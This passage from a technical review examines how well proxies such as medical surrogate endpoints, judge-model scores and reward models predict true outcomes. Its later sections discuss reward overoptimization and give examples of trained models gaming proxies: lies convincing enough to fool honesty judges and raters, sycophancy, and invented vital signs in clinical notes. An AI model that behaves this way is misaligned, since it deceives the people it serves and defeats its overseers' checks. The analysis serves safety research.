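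with a variance of (1 − R²) · V_Y around it. No treatment needs to have a significant effect for this to work, because small differences between trials also carry information about the relationship.

Their main example compared two chemotherapy regimens for advanced ovarian cancer, with the time until the cancer progressed as the proxy for survival. They had 1,194 patients but only four trials, so they treated each hospital in the two larger trials as its own trial, for a total of 50. The trial-level R² was 0.94 and the unit-level R² was 0.89. They also used the hospital data to predict the result of one of the smaller trials, where the treatment had raised log time to progression by 0.25. The predicted effect on log survival time was 0.17, and the actual effect was 0.14. But the prediction had a standard error of 0.13, so even with a trial-level R² of 0.94, it couldn't show that the treatment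 lengthened survival.

In the eye-disease trial where the proportion explained had been uninformative, the method gave a trial-level R² of 0.69 and a unit-level R² of 0.48 across 36 centres. Buyse and colleagues concluded that vision at six months is a poor surrogate for vision at one year.

Using hospitals as trials left some units with as few as two patients. In a unit that small, one unusually healthy patient in the treated group will push the estimated effects on the proxy and the outcome in the same direction, so the estimates can agree across hospitals even if the true effects don't. A model that separates chance variation among patients from real variation among units is less affected by this. In the ovarian data, such a model gave almost the same R² (0.95), but its standard error was 0.10 instead of 0.02.

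### Kidney function and breast cancer

Chronic kidney disease can take 10 to 20 years to progress to kidney failure, so trialists want to judge treatments by how much they slow the loss of kidney function. The usual measure is the slope of the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the yearly change in how fast the kidneys filter blood. *A meta-analysis of GFR slope as a surrogate endpoint for kidney failure* used individual data on 186,312 participants in 66 trials. The trials covered 17 interventions and four broad groups of disease (Odler and Fu, 2024, *eGFR slope as a primary endpoint for clinical trials of CKD progression*).

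*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial-level R² of 0.97 (95 percent credible interval 0.82 to 1.00) for the slope in filtration over three years. Slowing the loss of filtration by an extra 0.75 ml per minute per year was associated with a 23 percent lower rate of the clinical endpoint. The fitted line also passed close to the origin, so a treatment that didn't change the slope in filtration would have little predicted effect on the endpoint. A high R² doesn't ensure that the line passes near the origin, because if all 17 interventions had caused the same extra harm by some other route, the points would still lie on a line, but the line would sit lower.

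Part of this agreement comes from how the researchers defined the endpoint. Besides dialysis and transplants, it included a doubling of blood creatinine and a filtration rate below 15, which are themselves measures of kidney function. The result is still much stronger than most, and US and European regulators accept the slope as a primary endpoint.

The evidence is weaker in breast cancer. *Progression-free survival 2 (PFS2) as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival (OS)* examined the time until a patient's cancer progresses for a second time, on the treatment that follows the trial drug. Across 15 trials, the trial-level R² with survival was 0.51. The confidence interval for the correlation ran from 0.20 to 0.89, so PFS2 might explain between 4 and 80 percent of the variation in survival effects. Trialists would use PFS2 to predict later survival results. A comparison of early PFS2 results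 with long-term survival in nine trials gave a lower R² of 0.31, and the interval for the correlation included zero.

There is no international agreement on how high R² must be. The German institute IQWiG, which assesses the benefits of new drugs, calls a correlation high if the lower end of its confidence interval is at least 0.85, as *Radiographic progression-free survival as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival* explains. That corresponds to an R² of 0.72. The kidney slope meets this threshold, but the breast cancer measure doesn't.

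Even strong evidence for a surrogate applies only to similar treatments. According to Taylor and colleagues, LDL cholesterol is a valid surrogate for cardiovascular death with statins but seems less predictive with fibrates, another class of drugs that alter blood fats. The framework they describe ranks trial-level evidence highest, but that evidence may lose this rank if it comes from a different disease or class of treatment. Buyse and colleagues call it a "leap of faith" to assume that a new treatment will follow the relationship found with earlier ones.

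### The surrogate threshold effect

A doctor can't use an R² of 0.64 to decide what to do with a trial result. In *Surrogate threshold effect*, Burzykowski and Buyse (2006) proposed a more practical number, the smallest effect on the proxy that predicts a non-zero effect on the outcome. To find it, an analyst takes the predicted effect on the outcome for each possible effect x on the proxy, subtracts a margin for uncertainty (1.96 standard deviations for a 95 percent interval), and finds the x at which the result is zero.

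*Clinical endpoints in trials of metastasis-directed therapy in oligometastatic cancer* gives an example from 18 randomized trials in patients whose cancer had spread to only a few places. The proxy was survival without progression, and the threshold was a hazard ratio of 0.79, meaning that a treatment must cut the rate of progression or death by at least 21 percent before the model predicts longer survival. The correlation was 0.80, with an interval from 0.64 to 0.91, so this proxy would fail the German standard, but a trial with a large enough effect on it could still be informative. The threshold varied greatly with the number of tumour sites allowed, from 0.80 in six trials with a limit of three to 0.58 in nine with a limit of five, although those groups are too small for precise estimates.

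*A Unified Framework for the Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints* (Molenberghs, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2010) separates the uncertainty in such a prediction into three parts. Enrolling more patients in the new trial reduces the error in its measured effect on the proxy. Adding past trials reduces the error in the estimated relationship. Only a better proxy would reduce the third part, the remaining scatter (1 − R²) · V_Y. A proxy with an R² near one can therefore still have an impractically high threshold if the relationship was estimated from few trials.

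### Applying the method to language models

Schultzberg applies this approach to products built on language models, treating each product change as the equivalent of a trial. In his running example, a judge model scores whether an automated customer-support agent's replies resolve the customer's problem. The true outcome is whether the problem stays resolved for a week without human help.

He first proves that unit-level and trial-level validity are independent by constructing a case of each without the other. In one case, every change raises the score by δ, either 1 or 2. Within each experiment, the outcome equals the score multiplied by c/δ, plus noise, where c is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Prentice's central condition holds exactly, because a change affects the outcome only through the score. But the effect on the outcome is δ · c/δ = c, which is as likely to be harmful as beneficial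 whether the score rose by 1 or by 2.

The other construction reverses this. Each change raises both the score and the outcome by δ, but independent noise affects each measure. The effect on the score matches the effect on the outcome perfectly across changes, but Prentice's condition fails within any one experiment. The score is only a noisy sign of what the change did, so knowing whether a user received the change still helps predict the outcome once the score is known.

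Buyse and colleagues wanted a surrogate to be valid at both the unit and trial levels, and doubted that one with a weak unit-level association could be any good. Schultzberg requires only the trial level, which is reasonable for deciding whether to release a finished product. But a training target needs association at both levels. In the second construction, an individual answer's score is unrelated to its quality, so rewarding high-scoring answers would reinforce noise.

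### Correcting for noise

A record of past changes contains only estimates of their effects, and errors in those estimates make the relationship look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's example, the true effects on the score have a variance of 4 across changes and the measurement error has a variance of 1, so true differences make up 4/5 of the observed variance. For the outcome, both variances are 0.09, so the share is 1/2. A true R² of 0.6 then appears as

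0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

To correct this, he subtracts the known error variances from the observed ones. The observed variances of 5 and 0.18 become 4 and 0.09, and R² returns to 0.6. The covariance needs no correction as long as the errors in score and outcome are unrelated.

If the errors in the score and the outcome are correlated, as they can be when a team measures both on the same conversations, the correction can make a proxy look far too good. In Schultzberg's simulations with a true R² of 0.6, the average estimate was 0.86 when the errors had a correlation of 0.3, and 0.98 when it was 0.5. The estimate can be just as misleading if the record includes only changes that passed an earlier check on the score. Such a record covers a narrow range of scores, so subtracting the error variance can remove more variation than the data contain. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the estimated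 R² came out as 1.

### Ship, test or stop

With the corrected figures, Schultzberg computes a surrogate threshold effect for releasing a change:

threshold = μ_S + (z · √v − μ_Y)(V_S + σ²) / C.

Here σ² is the error variance of the new score measurement, v is the variance of the outcome effect that remains once the score is known, and z is set by the risk the company will accept (1.28 for a 10 percent chance that the change does not help). In the example, the average change raises the score by 0.5 points and the resolution rate by 0.05. The rule is then:

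- Ship the change if the score rises by at least 2.94 points.
- Stop if the score falls by at least 3.02 points.
- Run an experiment on live users in every other case.

The rule ships 14 percent of changes, stops 6 percent and sends the remaining 80 percent to an experiment. The threshold for shipping would be 4.84 points with an R² of 0.3 and 1.85 points with an R² of 0.9. Doubling the noise in the new score measurement raises the threshold from 2.94 to 5.18 points.

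About 5 percent of the shipped changes fail to help, which is half the accepted risk, because most clear the threshold comfortably. A team that keeps revising a change until it just passes would lose that margin. The rule also limits how often shipped changes fail but not how severe those failures are, and a safety team may care more about the worst ones.

In practice, a company has to estimate these quantities from its own records. Schultzberg simulated this with a 5 percent target. The resulting rule exceeded the target 20 percent of the time with 100 past changes and 6 percent of the time with 400.

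### Mixing different kinds of change

Schultzberg's most important warning for safety work concerns pooling. Take two classes of change, and suppose that within each class the effects on score and outcome are unrelated and both have a variance of 1. In one class both effects average −3, and in the other both average +3. Pooling them adds 9 to each variance and creates a covariance of 9, so

R² = 9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81,

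although the score predicts nothing within either class.

A developer could easily produce this result. Newer generations of a model might both score higher on an honesty test and be more honest than older ones, while small adjustments to a given model change its score and its actual honesty independently. If the developer pooled data from both kinds of comparison, the score would seem valid for judging adjustments. Schultzberg sees the common practice of validating a benchmark by comparing very different models as the extreme case of this mistake.

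A less artificial simulation mixed a class with an R² of 0.72 and one with an R² of 0.02, which gave a pooled estimate of 0.27. A rule based on that estimate had a target failure rate of 5 percent, but 10.6 percent of the changes it shipped from the weaker class failed to help. The correct threshold for that class was 13.5 points, which would have sent all of its changes to an experiment.

Buyse and colleagues, by contrast, argue that variety among trials increases confidence in a surrogate, provided the relationship stays the same across settings. Schultzberg proposes fitting the relationship separately in each class of changes and testing whether the slopes agree. But an analyst can only compare labelled classes. When one change in five came from an unlabelled class with a weaker relationship, his method estimated the overall R² almost correctly (0.34, and the true value was 0.33), yet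 26 percent of shipped changes failed to help, against a target of 10 percent.

### A test on 183 headlines

Schultzberg tried the whole procedure on public data from Upworthy, a media site that showed different headlines for the same article to randomly chosen readers and counted their clicks. He took one pair of headlines from each of 183 tests. GPT-4o mini rated each headline five times, from 0 to 100, for how clearly it told readers what they would get. He wanted to know whether a change in this rating predicted a change in clicks.

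The proxy hardly predicted changes in the outcome, with a corrected R² of 0.023. Noise can't explain this, since it would have hidden only about a third of any real relationship. The rule's threshold for choosing a headline without a test was 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so every headline had to be tested.

The result isn't surprising, because a headline can attract clicks by withholding what the article is about, and the judge gave such headlines lower scores. Schultzberg offers the result as an illustration of the method, and it isn't evidence against better-matched scores. When he divided the tests into ten classes by the type of wording changed, no class had more than 27 tests or showed a clear relationship.

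### Do reward-model scores predict the trained model?

Nobody trained a model on the headline ratings. The closest evidence about training concerns reward models, which developers usually compare by ranking accuracy, the share of test prompts on which the reward model gives the preferred answer the highest score. Earlier studies found that ranking accuracy often poorly predicts how good a language model will be after training on the reward. One reason is that a reward model can rank answers correctly but give them all nearly the same reward, which makes learning slow. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train four small language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families on each of 13 reward models, with three runs per pairing. They used a separate reward model as a stand-in for true quality. The rank correlation between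 a reward model's accuracy and the trained model's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

With only 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.8, so each correlation is weak evidence on its own. The overall pattern is more convincing because similar results appeared with other prompts, a different stand-in for quality, and a GPT model as the judge. These correlations compare different proxies, whereas a trial-level R² would follow one proxy across many interventions. They show that a common test of a proxy is a poor predictor of what happens when developers train on it.

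Shang and colleagues explain this by analysing which answers gain probability during training. In a simplified setting, training pushes an answer up or down at a rate of

π(y) · (r(y) − r̄),

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) is its reward and r̄ is the average reward of the model's answers. Suppose a model gives a frank answer 1 percent of the time, an evasive one 30 percent and a false one 69 percent, and that their true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1. The table compares training on these rewards with training on a faulty reward that gives the evasive answer −1.

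| Answer | Probability | Push with true rewards | Push with faulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 1% | +0.014 | +0.020 |
| Evasive | 30% | +0.372 | −0.006 |
| False | 69% | −0.386 | −0.014 |

With the true rewards, the push towards the evasive answer is 26 times as strong as the push towards the frank one, because the model already gives the evasive answer so often. In controlled runs with these reward values, Shang and colleagues found that the model settled on the mediocre answer for a long time under the true reward, but moved directly to the best answer under the faulty one. An error that lowers a reward model's accuracy can therefore speed up training.

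Other errors make little difference, such as a wrong reward for an answer the model almost never gives. The harmful errors are high rewards for bad answers and moderate rewards for bad answers that the model already gives often. Shang and colleagues revised the accuracy measure to ignore mistakes about answers that score below the model's average. The revised measure usually predicted the trained model's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4.

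They found a related problem with partial credit. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions about the form of an answer, such as starting with a verb. When one of the two was much easier for the model, giving half the reward for each could teach it only the easy one. Rewarding only answers that followed both could teach it both. An honesty score that gives credit for evasion might have the same effect as partial credit, and MASK's main score gives evasive answers as much credit as truthful ones.

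The main consequence for validation is that the effect of an error depends on which answers the starting model tends to give. A reward that works well for one model may work badly for another, even with the same prompts and training method. The experiment can't show what happens with harms that neither reward model detects, since an answer that both wrongly scored highly would count as an improvement.

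### The record that safety training would need

To apply the meta-analytic method to an honesty score, a developer would need records of many training runs, each with the change in the score, the change in real honesty and the margin of error for both. The records would have to include runs the developer abandoned because the score fell, since leaving them out would create the same selection problem as in Schultzberg's pre-screened records.

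If the true R² is 0.6 and nothing is measured with error, 20 runs would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.26 to 0.82, and 100 runs would narrow it to about 0.47 to 0.71. Meeting the German standard would take about 15 runs if the true correlation were 0.95, and about 86 if it were 0.90. Measurement error increases the number of runs needed in each case.

The runs must also belong to one class, which the developer should define before looking at the results. The class should specify the score and the training method, so if an honesty score will be used as a reward in reinforcement learning, the record must consist of runs that used it as the reward. The evidence on reward models suggests that the class should also specify the starting model. Few developers will have dozens of comparable runs on a large model. They could do many on small models, but would then have to assume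 that the relationship carries over to large ones.

Measuring the outcome is even harder when the harm is rare. Suppose a model deceives users in about 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and the true effects of different training runs on this rate have a standard deviation of 0.5 per 1,000. Suppose also that the score has no measurement error and the true R² is 0.6.

| Labelled conversations per model | Share of outcome variance that is real | Apparent R² |
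|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11% | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 56% | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | 93% | 0.56 |

A hundred runs with 10,000 conversations each would require a million labels for the trained models alone. Schultzberg's correction could in principle recover the true R² from fewer labels, but it becomes unreliable when noise dominates. The typical error was 0.28 in his simulations with 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5, and twice as much noise as real variation in both measures. With 1,000 labels per model, the outcome in this example would have eight times as much noise as real variation. For a harm that occurs once in a million conversations, nearly every run would record no cases, so the correlation could not be meaningfully estimated.

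More labels don't help with harms that raters can't detect. If raters don't recognise a lie, they label the answer honest. If some training runs make a model's lies more convincing to both the honesty judge and human raters, the judge's score and the recorded outcome improve together. The trial-level association is then strong because both measures fail in the same runs. Schultzberg's correction doesn't remove this error, because it subtracts only random noise.

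Developers can avoid this problem by using models trained to keep known secrets, like the 13 that Cooney and colleagues built. With a large set of such models, they could calculate a real trial-level R² for a probe or an honesty judge. But that R² would describe lies that researchers had planted, and the relationship might differ for another class of lies, those that arise as a side effect of training on the score.

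A record can also become outdated. Once a developer accepts runs based on the score alone, it stops measuring outcomes for the runs with the highest scores, unless it audits some of them at random. Also, if past runs raised the honesty score by at most five points, the record contains no evidence about a run that raises the score by thirty.

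## How far a proxy can be optimized before it fails

A proxy that is reliable under a small change may fail under a larger one. Medical researchers rarely have to judge a proxy far outside the range of past effects, because a drug changes a biomarker by a limited amount. Training, however, can keep raising a score for as long as the developer runs it.

The closest medical parallel to how far a proxy is optimized is the dose of a drug. A good trial result at 10 milligrams doesn't show that the drug is safe at 100 milligrams. The ACCORD trial similarly compared intensive with standard control of blood glucose, and more patients died under intensive control.

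For training, the usual measure of dose is the KL divergence from the starting model, in units called nats. Best-of-n sampling is the simplest case. The model writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, which moves the distribution of answers by

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the original policy is 0.6 nats for n = 4, 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. When n is large, each further nat takes nearly three times as many samples.

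Optimization differs from a drug dose in that further training produces a different model, whereas a larger dose contains more of the same molecule. The nat is also a less dependable unit than the milligram. In a post on best-of-n sampling, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, but warned that "not all nats are equal". When the total number of nats is small, best-of-n sampling gains more per nat than reinforcement learning does.

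### The curves of 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true reward changes as optimization against a proxy increases. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized language models from the GPT-3 family against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

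Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the price of the KL penalty). The score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, true reward rises to 2.5 at d = 5 and is back to zero at d = 10. These round numbers are only an illustration, since reaching d = 5 by best-of-n sampling would take about 200 billion answers per prompt.

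For reinforcement learning, a different curve fitted better:

R = d(α − β log d).

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the true reward under reinforcement learning peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7 and returns to zero when d is about 7.4. It declines more gradually than with best-of-n sampling because it always returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks, instead of twice that distance.

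Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so the gold score fell more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization than a smaller one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

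Adding a KL penalty made training settle closer to the starting model, much as stopping early would have, but did not raise the gold score at any given distance from that model. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

They also predicted the effect of collecting fresh labels and refitting the proxy during training. If k rounds cover equal distances and the constants stay the same, the final gold score rises by β·d·log k. In the reinforcement learning example above, two rounds instead of one would raise the score at the old peak from 1.36 to 2.30. The formula can't hold for large k, because each round would then cover a very short distance, where the formula breaks down.

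These experiments treat the gold model's scores as the truth, so they can't detect answers that fool the gold model. Gao and colleagues also advise against extrapolating their curves to models that can deliberately manipulate a proxy.

### What later work confirmed and changed

Quality also rises and then falls when a model is optimized without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train directly on preference pairs, and used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. The formula from reinforcement learning fitted these results too, with about half the typical error of a quadratic curve.

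*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained on medical rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge checks one by one, and tested on a different medical benchmark. Both scores rose at first. The benchmark score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the rubric score kept rising to 72 percent.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a budget of K nats, the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to

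√min(log M, K).

Once K exceeds log M, where M is the number of comparisons, the data can no longer reliably guide further optimization. The safe amount of optimization therefore grows only logarithmically with M. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by about 41 percent.

The proof by Aouad and colleagues treats the true reward of each answer as independent of all the others, so a comparison carries no information about answers outside the dataset. Real reward models do generalize, so the experiment matters more than the proof. It used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M explained 95 to 99 percent of the variation in peak gold reward, while growth proportional to M explained about half. With the smallest proxy, log M without the square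 root fitted about equally well. They selected and reweighted sampled answers but didn't train a language model, so the rule is untested for reinforcement learning.

Other work shows that true reward doesn't always rise and then fall as optimization increases. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong without changing the ranking, so picking the highest-scoring answer can't do systematic harm. The risk of harm depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the answers that optimization selects.

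### Why the highest scores matter most

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies questions whose answers are either right or wrong. Best-of-n sampling succeeds if the best-scoring right answer scores higher than the best-scoring wrong one. When n is small, the outcome depends on how typical right and wrong answers compare. When n is large, it depends on which group has more answers with extremely high scores. As n grows, the success rate can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

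The same reasoning applies to an honesty judge. Suppose both groups' scores follow normal distributions, with mean μ_h and standard deviation σ_h for honest answers, and μ_l and σ_l for lies. If honest answers score higher on average but the lies' scores are more spread out, the best lie catches up with the best honest answer at about

n* = exp((μ_h − μ_l)² / 2(σ_l − σ_h)²).

The table uses a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for honest answers, and a mean of 0 for lies.

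| Standard deviation of lies' scores | Pairs in which the honest answer scores higher | n at which lies catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 76% | Never |
| 1.2 | 74% | About 270,000 |
| 1.3 | 73% | About 260 |

A developer who validated these judges by how often they rank a pair of answers correctly would find them nearly identical. That test shows whether choosing the better one helps, but it gives almost no information about choosing the best of 1,000.

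Yano and colleagues also propose a way to estimate n* without labels. They fit two overlapping normal distributions to the scores and assume that the one with the higher mean belongs to the correct answers. For an honesty proxy, that assumption is part of what the developer is trying to test. If a model's lies are polished enough to score higher on average than its honest answers, the method labels the lies as correct and the honest answers as incorrect.

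Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask the corresponding question about training with a KL penalty in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the proxy as true quality plus an error. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential decay. A normal distribution is light-tailed because each further step from the average is far less likely than the last.

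If the error is heavy-tailed, a model can get a high average proxy score while barely moving from its starting point. It only needs one answer in every t to have a proxy score that is too high by t or more, which raises the average by at least about one unit, however large t is. The table shows how far the model must move, in nats, if the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, and if errors follow a standard normal distribution.

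| Size of error, t | Cost with heavy-tailed error | Cost with normal error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 nats | 5 nats |
| 100 | 0.08 nats | 50 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.01 nats | 500 nats |

When a proxy's error is heavy-tailed, a model can exploit larger errors with less KL divergence from the original model, and the divergence needed approaches zero. Almost all of the model's answers stay the same, so its true quality hardly changes however high its proxy score climbs. When the error is light-tailed, exploiting large errors this way requires too much divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit.

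*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that if a score's error is independent of true quality, selecting for a high score can't make the average outcome worse than random selection would. If the error depends on quality, selection can do worse than random even when the judge's scores are correct on average at every level of quality. Safety scores probably violate independence, because a persuasive lie is both bad and easy to overrate.

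Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text that one of the models would greatly overrate. Using the best string they found in 1 percent of answers would have added more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. But scores that look light-tailed on ordinary text may not stay that way. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes an experiment in which exploiting a reward model produced heavy-tailed rewards. Gold reward rose sharply and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but it usually rose and levelled off under a penalty based on Rényi divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are.

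An honesty grade from 0 to 10 or a refusal check has a maximum, so it can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense. A probe's final probability also has a maximum, but the sum w·h + b used to compute it does not, so a developer who trains on the sum loses that protection. A score with a maximum can still be unsafe to optimize, because many of the answers that get full marks may be lies.

### A geometric account and a stopping rule

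*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the rise and fall without appealing to random error. The paper describes a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Expected reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies. The possible policies form a region with flat sides, and each reward function corresponds to a direction within it.

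In an invented example, let x be the amount of fact-checking in a model's answers and y the amount of candid-sounding language. Answers have limited room, so 2x + y can't exceed 3. The judge's score is x + y, but the true value is x + 0.2y. Training starts with both at zero and always moves in the direction that raises the score fastest.

| Stage | x | y | Judge's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
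| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Room runs out | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| End of training | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.6 |

At first, fact-checking and candid-sounding language can both increase, and the true value rises with the score. Once there is no room for more of either, the only way to raise the score is to replace fact-checking with candid-sounding language, which lowers the true value. This happens because the limit changes which improvements are still possible, not because the proxy has become less accurate.

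The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues requires knowing only an upper bound θ on the angle between the true reward and the proxy. The rule stops training when the gain in proxy reward per unit of change in the policy falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. Past that point, further training would start to lower the reward under at least one reward function within θ of the proxy, which could be the true one.

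In the example, the angle is 34 degrees and the threshold is 0.78. The gain per unit falls from 1.41 to 0.45 when training reaches a constraint, so the rule stops training at the right moment. A developer who wrongly assumed an angle of at most 15 degrees would get a threshold of 0.37 and train past the peak. The rule can also stop too early. If the true value were 0.2x + y, which is at the same angle on the other side of the proxy, further training would have raised it from 1.2 to 3.

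Karwowski and colleagues tested this account in small simulated environments, such as grids and trees, with randomly drawn rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Calculating how often a language model takes every possible action would be much harder, and someone would still have to justify the angle.

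### Accurate on average, wrong where it matters

Developers usually validate a judge on a sample of the starting model's answers, but a low average error on that sample doesn't ensure that the trained model will be good. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a simple example. Suppose 99 percent of the starting model's answers are good, with a true value of 0, and 1 percent are bad, with a true value of −1. The judge scores the good answers correctly but gives the bad ones +1. Its mean squared error is only 0.04, and a sample of 100 answers has a 37 percent chance of containing no bad ones.

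Write λ for the price of the KL penalty. At the exact optimum, training multiplies the odds of a bad answer by exp(1/λ):

| KL price, λ | Bad answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive a general bound on this damage. They compare a model trained on the proxy with one trained on the true reward at the same λ. If both rewards are bounded, the loss in true reward is at most

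C(λ) × (standard deviation of the true reward) × (root-mean-square error of the proxy),

with the last two terms measured on the starting model's answers. This seems to promise that a small average error is enough, but the constant C(λ) can be very large when the penalty is weak. In the example above, the two measured terms multiply to 0.02. The actual loss is 0.023 at λ = 1 and nearly 1 at λ = 0.1, so C must be at least 1.2 in the first case and at least 50 in the second. A validation result that reports only the proxy's average error leaves out the term that grows with optimization.

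They also show that a developer can predict the gain before training. At the exact optimum, training on a score r changes any measure r′ by the covariance between r′ and exp(r/λ), divided by the average of exp(r/λ), with both computed over the starting model's answers. r′ can be true honesty if the developer has labelled those answers for honesty. In the experiments, the estimated gain in the reward itself usually settled with fewer than 1,000 answers per prompt. It settled more slowly with a weak penalty, because a few high-scoring answers then dominate the average. If the sample contains no bad answers, the estimate will predict no harm at any λ.

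The prediction also assumes that training reaches the optimum. In tests by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, two common reinforcement learning algorithms fell well short of the best possible reward at each KL divergence, while best-of-n sampling came close.

Their paper also gives a reason to average several reward models. If the models' errors are independent and cancel out on average, the loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models. But honesty judges built from similar language models may make the same errors, which averaging doesn't remove. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains against a set of possible proxies that are sufficiently correlated with the true reward. The developer must then decide how strong that correlation is, much as they must supply an angle for Karwowski's rule.

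### Choosing which answers to label

Dandapanthula and colleagues propose labelling the answers that optimization is likely to favour and correcting the judge before the main training run. Their method, envelope sampling, starts from a set of rewards that could plausibly be the true one. For each possible answer, it finds the highest probability that a model trained on any one of those rewards would give that answer. It then samples answers for labelling in proportion to these probabilities.

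A bound on the loss explains this choice. Counting the KL penalty as a cost, the loss from training on the corrected judge is at most

C × V / 2λ.

V is the variance of the corrected judge's remaining error among the labelled kinds of answers. C is the largest ratio between how often any plausible trained model would give an answer and how often that answer appears in the labelling sample. If an answer almost never appears in the sample but training could make it common, C is very large. Envelope sampling minimizes the worst-case value of C.

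In practice, the developer first trains a model against the uncorrected judge and then samples from it, giving extra weight to its rarer answers. The theory assumes that the true reward and the corrected judge both lie within a set distance of the original judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually can't verify this assumption.

They tested the method on clinical notes, using a judge that rewarded complete documentation. Such a judge overrates notes with invented vital signs, which were rare in the starting model's output. Another language model revised the judge's rubric after seeing eight labelled notes, drawn either from the starting model or by envelope sampling. They then trained the note-writing model on each revised judge, with a stronger language model standing in for physicians:

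| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality of notes |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge revised with ordinary samples | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge revised with envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The improvement over the starting model is tiny, so the main benefit was avoiding harm.

A second experiment tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. The starting model answered 3.1 percent of questions incorrectly. Optimizing for a judge that rewarded agreement raised this to 37.7 percent. Labeling 256 ordinary samples left the error rate above 33 percent, while labeling 256 envelope samples reduced it to 2.1 percent. The test allowed only two answers per question and calculated the optimum exactly, so it is stronger evidence for the value of choosing the right answers to label than for how a real training run would turn out.

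With envelope sampling, a developer can deliberately produce the cases in which the proxy is most likely to fail, using few resources and without harming anyone. This is an advantage over medical trials, where researchers validate a surrogate on the patients they have.

### Can a developer locate the breaking point in advance?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that developers can't know how far a proxy can be optimized before it fails. Whether strong optimization helps or harms depends on how the tail of the proxy's error compares with the tail of true quality, and nobody can know the error's tail because nobody can write down the true goal as a formula. The paper considers harm from continued optimization a plausible default, and concludes that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimize.

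People can sometimes measure what they can't define. No one has a formula for honesty, but people can often tell whether a particular answer is honest, and labelled answers can support a forecast of how far a proxy can be optimized before it fails. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve up to 6 nats of optimization and correctly predicted it up to 10. The evidence also doesn't establish that optimizing a proxy does harm by default. True reward fell in about a fifth of the cases Karwowski and colleagues tested, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. However, these results come from small environments and older reward models, so they are weak evidence about current systems.

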